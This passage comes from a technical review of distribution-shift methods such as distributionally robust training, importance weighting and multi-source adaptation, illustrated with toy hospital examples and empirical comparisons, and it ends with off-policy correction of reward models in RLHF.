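Sutter and colleagues justify choosing the closest distribution with a theorem. If a very large source sample satisfied the known facts about the target by chance, its members would look like draws from that distribution. But hospitals don't differ by chance, so the theorem is a weak reason to expect real targets to resemble that distribution.

The second step adds a small worst-case margin, because the developer computes the closest distribution from a limited sample. The adversary may choose any distribution that satisfies the facts and lies within a radius $r$ of the closest one. Suppose the manager says that between 35% and 45% of patients are older, and that stays can only be 2 or 6 days. The closest distribution has 35% older patients and gives a prediction of 3.4. A radius of 0.005 lets the adversary raise the share to about 40%, which raises the prediction to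 3.6. Once the radius reaches about 0.02, the prediction stays at 3.8, because the known range caps the share at 45%.

The radius $r$ also determines how reliable the worst-case bound is. With $N$ source examples, the probability that the model's loss on the closest distribution exceeds the bound falls roughly like $e^{-rN}$. Sutter and colleagues prove that no other bound with this reliability is less conservative for large samples. With 1,000 patients of two kinds and a radius of 0.02, their finite-sample version puts the failure probability below about 0.2%. This guarantee covers sampling error, but the model's loss can still exceed the bound on a target that satisfies the facts and lies outside the ball.

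The method needs no target inputs, only the facts and a source that contains every kind of case the facts require. In a simulation with five input features, it had about the same target loss as importance weighting with the true weights, and its loss varied less between runs. In a test on heart-disease records, Sutter and colleagues trained a model on 20 patients from the oldest fifth of the men. For some radii, the model misclassified about as many patients as one trained on all 303 records. But the facts in this test were unusually good, because they included the average of every feature and the share of patients with heart disease, all accurate to within 0.001.

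### Known inputs, uncertain outputs

With only a sample of target inputs, we can't tell whether the outputs have changed too. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, gives the example of a state government that must decide who should join an employment programme, using a randomised trial from another state. The government can compare its residents' ages and past earnings with those of the trial's participants and reweight the trial, but it can't learn from this how its own residents would respond. Kido therefore fixes the inputs at their target distribution and takes the worst case only over outcomes, in a Wasserstein ball around those of the trial. He finds that in special cases reweighting alone gives the same rule as this worst-case method.

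The same happens in the earlier example, where older patients stay 8 days instead of 6 and reweighting estimates a loss of 3.84 when the true loss is 9.28. That change moves stays by a root-mean-square of 1.26 days. Using a ball of this radius leaves the prediction at 3.6, so the model is no better, but it replaces the misleading estimate with a valid bound on the loss of about 10.4.

Robust bias-aware prediction, which Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart introduced in 2014, keeps the covariate-shift assumption and limits what the developer infers from the source outputs. The adversary chooses the probability of each label given each input, and the model pays the resulting log-loss on the target's inputs. The adversary's only constraint is that the averages of certain features of inputs and labels must match the averages in the source data. The best response to this adversary is

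$$\hat P(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{P_S(x)}{P_T(x)}\ \theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the parameters to learn. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, and it multiplies the model's score instead of the training loss. Take the hospital with 1% older patients in the source and 50% in the target, and a yes-or-no prediction whose score would give 88% confidence without a shift. The ratio is 0.02 for older patients and 1.98 for younger ones, so the same score gives 51% and 98%. For children, whom the source lacks, the ratio is zero and the prediction is an even split.

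Learning $\theta$ requires only unweighted source averages, so no training example gets a large weight. The developer still needs target inputs to estimate the ratio. With few features, the adversary has so much freedom that the predictions become uninformative. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) therefore uses kernels to supply many more features.

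They compared the method with kernel versions of ordinary training and importance weighting. The table gives log-loss in bits, followed by accuracy. I added the log-loss of a model that gives every class the same probability.

| Dataset (classes) | Equal probabilities | Ordinary training | Importance weighting | Robust bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (4) | 2.00 | 16.41, 37% | 87.69, 33% | 1.92, 38% |
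| Segment (7) | 2.81 | 9.62, 70% | 83.75, 37% | 2.53, 71% |
| Abalone (3) | 1.58 | 8.52, 43% | 6.91, 42% | 1.58, 46% |
| Handwritten 7s and 9s (2) | 1.00 | 0.44, 85% | 0.49, 86% | 0.42, 87% |

The very large reductions in log-loss come mostly from avoiding confident mistakes. On Vehicle and Abalone, the robust method's log-loss is barely better than that of predicting equal probabilities for all classes, and its accuracy is within a few points of ordinary training on every dataset. The comparison also puts importance weighting at a disadvantage, because for Vehicle and Segment the researchers took source and target data from opposite sides of the mean of one variable, which leaves little overlap.

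Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, centre their worst case on reweighted data. Their setting is a decision whose costs are uncertain, and their set contains possible outcomes, not distributions. They build it in three steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the typical size of the error.
2. On held-out source examples, find the smallest multiple of the typical error for which the intervals around the predictions contain, say, 80% of the total importance weight.
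3. Choose the decision that does best against the worst outcome in the interval.

In the toy hospital, an interval of 2.8 ± 0.8 days contains every younger patient and so covers 80% of the source. At a hospital with 40% older patients, it covers only 60%. With importance weights, younger patients account for 60% of the weight, so the interval must widen to ± 3.2 days to reach 80% coverage. Cai and colleagues prove that, apart from a small calibration error, coverage misses its goal by at most the total variation distance between the target and the developer's reweighted estimate of it. Without weights, this distance is 0.2 in the toy example, which equals the drop in coverage from 80% to 60%.

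In a simulation with eight input variables, prediction intervals were meant to cover 80% of target outcomes. Unweighted intervals covered 42%, and intervals weighted using a classifier covered 83%. With two variables, unweighted intervals covered 78%. The classifier used 4,000 unlabelled target inputs, far more than many developers will have.

Cai and colleagues also compare their approach with a worst-case ball around the source. In their example, a decision maker sees a signal and can bet that a related quantity is positive, bet that it is negative, or abstain. If signal and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the signal's mean is 0 in the source and 2 in the target, their formulas imply that at 80% confidence the decision maker abstains in about 12% of cases with the known shift and in more than 95% with a ball just large enough to contain the target. The ball is so conservative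 because it also includes targets where the quantity shifts and the signal doesn't. An adversary who could shift only the signal would leave the decisions unchanged, so the gain comes more from assuming covariate shift than from having a target sample.

### Weighting training and test examples

Importance weighting has trouble where the target is much denser than the source. Robust bias-aware prediction has trouble in the opposite case: where the source is much denser, its predictions can become overconfident. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two, with a weight $\beta(x)$ for training examples and a weight $\alpha(x)$ for test examples. The weights must satisfy

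$$\alpha(x)\,P_T(x)=\beta(x)\,P_S(x)$$

for every input. One choice uses a cap $C$:

$$\beta(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)},\,C\right),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\!\left(C\,\frac{P_S(x)}{P_T(x)},\,1\right)$$

In the hospital with 1% older patients in the source and 50% in the target, a cap of 10 reduces an older patient's training weight from 50 to 10. Capping alone would introduce a large bias, so the test weight of an older patient is also reduced, to 0.2. Older patients then contribute equally to the weighted training and test data, since 10 × 1% equals 0.2 × 50%. Younger patients keep a training weight of 0.505 and a test weight of 1.

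The weighted source data now give an unbiased estimate of a weighted average over the target. The method takes the worst case over all distributions that have the target's input distribution and match this estimate up to a tolerance. The smaller weights raise the effective sample size to 29% of $n$, from 4% under full importance weighting, but they lower confidence. The score that gave 88% for a younger patient gives 60% for an older one, compared with 51% under robust bias-aware prediction.

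Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives importance weighting, and setting every $\beta$ to 1 gives robust bias-aware prediction. The cap can also handle groups that occur in only one of the distributions. Children, who occur only in the target, get a test weight of zero, so the method guesses their labels at random. Patients who occur only in the source get a training weight of zero.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues' method assumes covariate shift and needs either target inputs or a known density ratio. They extend kernel mean matching to find the training and test weights directly. They prove bounds that reflect the larger effective sample size and report better classification than existing methods on synthetic and real data. The developer still has to choose how much confidence to give up, but a trained classifier's most likely label doesn't depend on the test weight $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ isn't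 needed to label new cases.

### Several labelled sources

With labelled data from several hospitals rather than one, a developer can see how the relation between inputs and outputs varies. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) assumes that the target's distribution of outputs given inputs is some mixture of those in the sources. It uses the inputs from an unlabelled target sample and optimises for the worst case over the mixtures. Group DRO also considers mixtures of sources, but mixes their inputs as well as their outputs.

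Their criterion is how much a model improves on a benchmark prediction, measured in squared error. If $f_l(x)$ is the average output in source $l$, minus the benchmark, the robust model is a weighted average of the $f_l$, with weights $q_l$ that are non-negative, sum to 1 and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_l q_l f_l(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The solution is the mixture closest to the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark for older patients is 6 days. If they stay 1 day longer than that at one source hospital and 3 days longer at another, the robust model predicts 7 days. If they stay 1 day less at the first and 3 days more at the second, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 cancel the differences, and the model predicts 6. The model keeps effects that the sources agree on and drops those whose direction varies.

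Minimising worst-case squared error favours the noisiest source. If older patients average 6 days with a variance of 5 at one hospital and 8 days with a variance of 1 at another, it predicts 6 days for them. Minimising worst-case regret gives 7 days whatever the variances, but Wang and colleagues show that this problem becomes NP-hard when the developer restricts the mixture weights to a general convex set.

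Such restrictions can use prior knowledge about which sources resemble the target. In a simulation where one of four sources made up 60% of the target's mixture, a narrow set centred on equal weights did worse than no restriction, but widening the set removed the harm. A set centred on weights fitted to 20 labelled target examples did better than no restriction at every radius tested.

Wang and colleagues also predicted fine-particle pollution in Beijing from weather data, with five monitoring sites as sources and seven as targets. For each season from 2013 to 2016, they measured performance at the worst target site. Their method did best in 15 of 16 seasons, but group DRO was slightly better in winter 2015. Importance weighting and ordinary training on the pooled data did worst in most seasons, which suggests that the relation between weather and pollution varied by site.

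Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, bring the idea to classification and add a worst case over the target's inputs, which helps when the target sample is small. Each training step has three parts:

1. Move the features of a target image, within a fixed distance, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
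2. Give more weight to the source models whose predicted labels produce the highest loss, within a fixed distance of a reference mixture.
3. Update the classifier on the moved features, with the mixture's predicted probabilities in place of the missing labels.

With only one source, they draw ten random subsamples and treat them as separate sources. They trained on photographs of house numbers and adapted to handwritten digits with ten unlabelled images per digit. Ordinary training reached 59.6% accuracy, an existing adaptation method called STAR reached 66.8%, and their method built on STAR reached 91.3%. These figures depend on using a few labelled target images to choose the two distances. When they chose the distances using source data alone, accuracy was 85.1%.

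On Waterbirds, they used three of the four groups as the source and the 56 waterbirds on land as the unlabelled target. Their method classified 87.3% of the target group correctly when tuned with labelled target images and 83.3% without them, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 61.4% for group DRO on the three source groups. Because the target contains only waterbirds, a classifier can raise its accuracy there by labelling more birds as waterbirds, and these figures don't measure any resulting loss of accuracy on landbirds.

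The method failed on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. Its accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training and 73.1% for group DRO with labelled target data. Random subsamples of one source probably all contain the same misleading correlation, and no mixture of them can reverse it.

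## Comparisons on real data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift themselves by subsampling a dataset, simulating a population or pasting birds onto backgrounds. These tests show whether a method can handle the kind of shift it was designed for, but not how common that kind is. To find that out, researchers have to use data from one real population to make predictions about another, then check them against what happened there.

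*Understanding covariate shift in model performance* (2016) compared ordinary logistic regression with a reweighted classifier on six chemical datasets whose inputs had shifted, and found no obvious advantage from the weights. The accuracy comparisons can't show whether this was because the model was close to well-specified, the weights were too noisy, or the relationship between inputs and outputs had also changed.

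### Predicting one laboratory's result from another's

Psychology offers better data, because large replication projects run the same experiment at dozens of sites. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) uses two of these projects. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated classic and newer findings, such as the effect of framing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together the projects contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

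For every pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one as the source and the other as the target. Each basic method used all the source data but only the participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The method's interval was supposed to contain the target site's estimated effect 95% of the time. The true effect at each site is unknown, so the intervals can only be checked against the estimate.

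The simplest interval assumes no shift, so it is centred on the source's estimate and allows only for sampling noise at the two sites. The reweighted intervals assume covariate shift and are centred on an estimate adjusted to the target's characteristics. Jin and colleagues made this adjustment with both a doubly robust estimator and entropy balancing, which weights the source data as evenly as possible while matching the target's averages.

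All of these intervals were too narrow and contained the target's result less than 95% of the time. The reweighted ones sometimes did even worse than the ones that ignored shift, because they underestimated the uncertainty left after the adjustment. Reweighting didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result either. (Jin and colleagues chart the coverage for each hypothesis and don't give one overall percentage in the main text.)

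This result is less favorable to reweighting than some earlier evaluations. Jin and colleagues mention a 2016 comparison by Kern, Stuart and colleagues on another multisite dataset, in which the adjusted estimates were unbiased when averaged over sites. But estimates that are 2 units too high at one site and 2 too low at the next are unbiased on average. Someone who has to predict the result at a single site needs to know the size of the typical error, which coverage measures.

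### Putting the two shifts on one scale

The gap between two sites splits into a part due to inputs and a part due to outputs given inputs. Suppose the toy hospital's model moves to a place where 40% of patients are older and older patients stay 8 days instead of 6. The mean stay is 4.4 days there and 2.8 at the old hospital. The age mix accounts for 0.8 days of the difference (3.6 − 2.8), and the longer stays account for the other 0.8 (40% × 2). In general, if $\phi$ is the quantity to average and $\phi_S(x)$ and $\phi_T(x)$ are its averages at input $x$ in the source and the target,

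$$\mathbb{E}_T[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_S[\phi]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[\phi_S(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[\phi_S(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[\phi_T(X)-\phi_S(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}$$

Comparing these two terms directly can mislead. If age had no effect on length of stay, the covariate term would be zero however much the age mix changed. Demographic variables often predict little about people's responses in psychology experiments, so the covariate term tends to be small even between very different groups of participants. This may partly explain why Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2023, cited by Jin and colleagues) could attribute less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites in welfare-to-work experiments to changes in the covariates.

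Jin and colleagues therefore divide each shift by the relevant standard deviation in the source. For $L$ uncorrelated covariates, their two measures are

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{(\mathbb{E}_T[X_l]-\mathbb{E}_S[X_l])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_S(X_l)}},\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[\phi-\phi_S(X)]}{\mathrm{sd}_S(\phi-\phi_S(X))}$$

Anyone with target inputs can compute the covariate measure $t_X$, because it doesn't involve outcomes. The conditional measure $t_{Y\mid X}$ requires target outcomes, which the replication projects have.

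On this scale, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites in both projects. The two shifts tended to increase together. Pairs with one site in the United States and one abroad usually had larger shifts of both kinds than pairs within the United States. Although covariates explained little of the gap between sites, they predicted roughly how large the unexplained part could be.

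Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern depends on the choice of measure. When they dropped the standardisation or used a less stable covariate measure, the relation disappeared or the intervals became much wider. A measure that reveals a pattern in two datasets could be less useful in a third, so their later test on separate data is important.

### Shift by chance

Why should two such different quantities be related? Jin and colleagues propose a model in which no adversary is at work and chance alone moves the population:

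1. Divide the source population into $M$ pieces of equal probability, according to people's observed characteristics $X$ and unobserved characteristics $U$.
2. Multiply each piece's probability by an independent positive random number, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the target.
3. Draw a sample from each population.

The model describes laboratories that all try to follow the same protocol but end up with slightly different participants for many small, unrelated reasons.

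The random numbers, once rescaled, are importance weights drawn by chance, whereas importance weighting estimates the weights from target data and worst-case training lets an adversary choose them. If the weights have variance $v$, an adversary can raise the average loss by $\sqrt v$ standard deviations of the loss, as in the chi-square ball. Independent random weights on $M$ pieces typically move the average by only $\sqrt{v/M}$ standard deviations, and they are as likely to lower it as to raise it. With 100 pieces, that is a tenth of the adversary's effect.

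For a quantity $\psi$, Jin and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the difference between the two sites' averages is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

$$\Big(\frac1{n_S}+\frac1{n_T}\Big)\mathrm{Var}(\psi)+\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid X,U]\big)$$

The first term is ordinary sampling noise. The second comes from the shift, whose strength is measured by $\delta^2$. The shift affects only the variation due to differences between people, because every laboratory randomly assigns participants to treatment with the same probability.

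The conditional shift tends to be smaller than the covariate shift because both are measured relative to standard deviations, and random treatment assignment adds to the standard deviation of $\phi$. In an experiment that treats half the participants, $\phi$ is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, so its average is the treatment effect. Someone whose outcome would be 7 with the treatment and 5 without it has a $\phi$ of either 14 or −10, depending on a coin toss, and the average is 2. Nearly all the variation in $\phi$ can come from the coin toss, which doesn't shift between sites. Age and education vary only between people, so a random shift moves their averages further relative to their standard deviations.

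But the model alone doesn't explain why the covariate shift should bound the conditional shift 95% of the time. With many covariates, it implies that the ratio $t_{Y\mid X}/t_X$ is roughly normal with a variance of at most 1. If the variance were exactly 1, the ratio would lie between −1 and 1 only 68% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a standard deviation of about 0.5, and only data can show whether the ratio varies that little across real sites. For a bound at a given confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest using about 0.75 times the normal quantile, which gives ±1.47 for 95%.

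### Intervals scaled by the observed shift

The practical proposal is to start from the reweighted estimate and extend the interval in both directions by $t_X$ times the source's standard deviation of $\phi-\phi_S(X)$.

In the noisy hospital, younger patients stay 1 or 3 days and older ones stay 6. Suppose the developer wants the average stay at a new hospital where 40% of patients are older. The share of older patients has moved by 0.2, which is half its standard deviation of 0.4, so $t_X$ is 0.5. The stays have a standard deviation of about 0.89 around their age group's average. With plenty of data, the interval is 3.6 ± 0.5 × 0.89, or about 3.15 to 4.05 days. It contains the true average if older patients at the new hospital stay 7 days, which makes the average 4.0, but not if they stay 8, which makes it 4.4.

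In the replication data, this interval reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals did too, but they were much wider. Jin and colleagues built them from a Kullback–Leibler ball centred on the source distribution after reweighting it to the target's inputs, so the adversary could change only the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. They set the radius to the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences across all pairs of sites. Computing this requires the target's outcomes, which a developer would not have in advance, and Jin and colleagues call the calibration unrealistic.

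They also compared the two methods when both had comparable information. They treated some hypotheses as past studies, with complete data from every site, and the rest as new studies. The past studies supplied typical values of the ratio $t_{Y\mid X}/t_X$ for the scaled interval and the radius for the worst-case ball. The scaled intervals had close to 95% coverage and were much shorter than the worst-case intervals. They were nearly as short as ideal intervals that used the true ratios.

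These results are only partly evidence against worst-case reasoning. The ball had a single radius, set by nearly the largest shift among all pairs, so two almost identical sites got the same protection as two very different ones. The scaled interval, by contrast, shrinks when the participants are alike. The main comparison doesn't include a ball whose radius also follows $t_X$, which would have been a closer competitor. Some of the extra width must therefore come from using one radius everywhere, and the rest from assuming an adversary. The study also concerns intervals for an average effect and involves no trained model, though a needlessly wide interval is the same problem as a needlessly cautious prediction.

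The results apply most directly to careful replications, where researchers try to keep everything the same. Jin and colleagues name several cases where the method would be inappropriate. If recruiters use quotas to give every site the same mix of age and gender, $t_X$ is close to zero and the interval becomes very narrow, even if the sites differ in other ways. Jin and colleagues say a worst-case analysis may then be necessary. Researchers who deliberately change the materials or the procedure may also measure a different quantity at each site. A hospital with a new discharge policy looks more like these cases than like a replication.

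As a partial test of the limits, Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 online and offline panels that researchers had chosen to be different. Reweighting was again insufficient. The covariate shift still bounded the conditional shift for most pairs, but by a much larger margin, so the scaled intervals were valid and shorter than the worst-case ones but far wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues attribute the larger margin to the way researchers who want variety vary the things they can observe. Calibrating on a subset of the panels made the intervals much shorter.

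### Worst-case training on tabular data

Tests of worst-case training usually evaluate individual predictions, often on tables of records such as census returns or bank calls. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compares its method with 30 others, averaging results over five datasets that cover income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables that predicts the label of a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the same table.

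| Method | Groups used in training | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| Worst-case training, CVaR | None | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| Worst-case training, chi-square ball | None | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Worst-case training, Kullback–Leibler ball | None | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Group DRO on clusters (GEORGE) | Estimated | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| Foundation model TabPFN | None | 73.8% | 47.9% |
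| TabPFN adapted with group DRO | Estimated | 79.3% | 72.6% |

Kim and colleagues pair an attribute, such as sex, with the label to form four groups. Their "mean group accuracy" is the average of the four groups' accuracies, weighted equally, and their worst-group score is the lowest of the four. They average both scores over several attributes. In the online shopping data, about 85% of sessions end without a purchase, so a classifier that always predicts "no purchase" would have an ordinary accuracy of about 85%, but it would score 50% on the mean and zero on the worst group.

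For the five datasets in the table, the training and test rows come from the same source, so the inputs don't shift. The only shift comes from the scoring, which treats the four groups as equally common. This also changes the relation between inputs and outputs. If sex is the attribute and high income the label, the scores correspond to a population where half the women and half the men have high incomes, whatever the real shares are. Importance weights estimated from the unlabelled test rows would all be close to 1, so importance weighting would reduce to ordinary training. The benchmark can compare kinds of worst-case training, but it has no input shift for importance weighting to correct.

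The chi-square ball beat the ordinary network by about three points on worst-group accuracy but lost about two points on mean accuracy. It improved worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets and lowered it on the bank data. Most of the loss in mean accuracy came from the taxi data, where it was seven points. Averaged over the datasets, the standard deviation of its worst-group accuracy across random seeds was about 2.4 points, nearly as large as the gain. The Kullback–Leibler ball was even less stable, with a worst-group accuracy of 47.9% and a standard deviation of 23.7 points on the taxi data.

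The two sets of numbers also come from different papers. Kim and colleagues trained the ordinary network themselves but copied the scores for the three balls from *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method. The ordinary network is Tong and colleagues' classifier without their reweighting, with four layers and their fixed settings, so the architectures may well match. Still, a three-point difference between separate sets of runs is weak evidence, especially when the methods that did worse were baselines in another group's paper.

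Tong and colleagues' own method is a kind of importance weighting toward a guessed target. It estimates how densely the training data fill each region and gives more weight to sparse regions, to make the dataset more uniform. On the five datasets, it reached 51.7% on the worst group and 70.8% on average, ahead of training with any of the three balls.

Estimated groups raised the worst-group score much more than the balls did. Hu and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this, since training against an adversary who may reweight any example tends to give the best classifier for the source. Kim and colleagues estimate groups by clustering the training rows of each label on the foundation model's internal representations. An automatic criterion picked two clusters per label on every dataset, giving four groups. Kim and colleagues then apply group DRO to these groups, training only a component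 with 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model, that adjusts which labelled rows the model attends to. In a simulation with two rare groups, a typical row from a rare group gave 23% of its attention to rows of its own group before this training and 56% afterwards.

A comparison within Kim and colleagues' study gives better evidence for the worst-case objective. They fine-tuned the same foundation model in five ways, from a small component up to the whole network, each with an ordinary objective and with group DRO. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 20.5 to 25.2 points in all five cases. Weighting the loss by inverse class frequency, which amounts to assuming a target with balanced labels, barely helped, raising the fully fine-tuned model's score from 48.0% to 48.4%.

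Some of the large gain comes from a good match between the training groups and the scoring groups, since both combine the label with one other division of the data. Changing the number of clusters can weaken that match, and worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.4% with eight clusters per label instead of two. Group DRO with the true groups, on an ordinary network, reached 71.8%, but someone must first label every training row with the attributes that will matter later.

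### A real change of population

Kim and colleagues also used US census data on income from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. In three settings they trained and tested in the same state, and in three they trained in one state and tested in another, with no data from the target state in training or validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for TabPFN and two adapted versions of it. One uses group DRO, and the other uses the team's earlier multi-source method, which takes the worst case over predictions based on different subsets of the data.

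| Trained in → tested in | TabPFN | Group DRO version | Multi-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Michigan → Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |

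Both versions help a lot when the source is Arizona or Michigan and do harm when it is Massachusetts. Moving to a new state hardly changes this. In Massachusetts, the unadapted model already does fairly well on its worst group, so performance on that group has less room to improve and more room to fall. Kim and colleagues suggest another cause for the loss in Michigan. The estimated groups may not match the groups used for scoring, since the loss goes away when they use the true groups. A developer without group labels can't easily tell in advance whether the methods will help or harm in their state.

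People's characteristics differ between states, and the way income depends on those characteristics probably does too. The study doesn't separate these two shifts, so it can't show which one the worst-case methods handled.

One of the 30 other methods, DistPFN, does use target inputs. To correct for label shift, it compares the model's average prediction over the unlabelled test rows with the label frequencies in the training data, and adjusts the predictions for the difference. In the three transfers between states, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 65.1%, while the group DRO version reached 68.3% and the multi-source version 71.9%. The scoring favours the methods without target data, because DistPFN adapts to the real mix of people in the new state, but the score treats four groups as equally common when they aren't. The order could be different on overall accuracy in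 the new state.

### Tuning on the target

Worst-case training has a radius, and importance weighting often has a cap or an exponent. If researchers choose these settings by measuring performance on labelled target data, a method meant for unseen targets has been tuned on the target. The candidates also include ordinary training, which is worst-case training with radius zero, so the tuned method can't do worse than ordinary training, apart from noise.

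Suppose a researcher tests worst-case training on two hospitals, one with 10% older patients and one with 40%, and tries four ambiguity sets.

| Largest share of older patients covered | Prediction | Excess loss at 10% | Excess loss at 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (ordinary training) | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
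| Best set for each hospital | 2.8, then 3.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |

With the best set for each hospital, worst-case training has one fifth the excess loss of ordinary training. But none of the four sets does better than ordinary training on average when fixed in advance, so the whole improvement comes from the tuning. Anyone with enough target labels to tune this way could also use them directly. Using the average of 50 stays from each hospital would give an expected excess loss of about 0.03 at the first and 0.08 at the second, without any data from the old hospital.

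A method can still outperform ordinary training when it isn't tuned on labelled target data. In the earlier test of the multi-source method on handwritten digits, such tuning accounted for only about a fifth of the gain over ordinary training. When a paper reports only the tuned result, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from tuning.

In the tabular study, Kim and colleagues avoid the problem for their own method. They stop training according to worst-group accuracy on source validation rows, using estimated groups. They set the radius of the input perturbations once, on the income data, and keep it for every other dataset. In the search for that radius, worst-group validation accuracy was 70.4% for each of the six values they tried, including zero. Letting the adversary move the inputs made no visible difference there, so the gains must come from other parts of the method.

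Group labels in the validation data are a milder form of the same leak. They reveal which groups the method will be scored on, though not the target's outcomes. Using them is reasonable if the developer knows which groups matter, but less so if the test is meant to represent an unforeseen shift.

A fair comparison of importance weighting and worst-case training would use the same network and the same real shift. It would give the target's inputs only to importance weighting, use no target outputs for tuning, and report both the loss on the actual target and the worst-group score. Wang and colleagues' test on air pollution in Beijing comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, since it applied importance weighting and group DRO to the same monitoring sites. But the methods also differed in whether they used one pooled source or several labelled ones.

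The replication projects have the right structure for a larger test. Thirty-six sites testing the same hypothesis give 1,260 ordered pairs of source and target, with outcomes for both. The number of pairs matters more here than the number of people, because the direction of the population shift can by itself determine whether ordinary training, importance weighting or worst-case training does best on a single pair.

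## Preference training of language models

A company that trains a chat assistant on human preferences faces distribution shift both with and without target data. The assistant's answers change during training, and the company can generate as many of the new ones as it likes. Its future users' preferences may also differ from those of the people who supplied the training data, and the company can't sample those users in advance.

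In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

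A score difference of 1.39, for example, corresponds to an 80% probability that the higher-scoring answer is chosen. Ordinary training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model's high-scoring answers more frequent, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

### Answers that drift away from the comparisons

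The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers from the original model. As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Its scores keep rising while the quality people perceive stalls or falls, a problem called overoptimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this problem as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model.

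Suppose the toy hospital uses a language model to write discharge notes of 50, 100 or 150 words. Patients like 100 words best and find the other two lengths equally poor, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The original model writes the three lengths 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. When a 100-word note is compared with one of another length, the other note has 50 words in 82% of cases, so the reward model learns to add reward for each word. Reinforcement learning then shifts the mix to 5%, 45% and 50%. The other note now has 150 words in 91% of cases, so the reward model should subtract reward for each word.

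Ackermann and colleagues correct this by giving each old comparison the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability of the prompt cancels. So does the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, which is the covariate-shift assumption. In the example, a comparison of 50 with 100 words gets a weight of 1/9 and a comparison of 100 with 150 words a weight of 5. The reward model then learns to subtract for length without any new comparisons.

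The developer doesn't have to estimate these weights, because both language models output the probabilities. Overlap also holds formally, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability. But each weight is a product of ratios, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers. If a pair of answers has 100 tokens, the weight is about 13,800 when each token is 10% more probable under the new model, and about 0.00003 when each is 10% less probable.

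Ackermann and colleagues limit the variance by replacing the old model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10. They then raise the ratio to the power 0.001. The two weights above become about 1.002 and 0.990, so this is very close to ordinary training.

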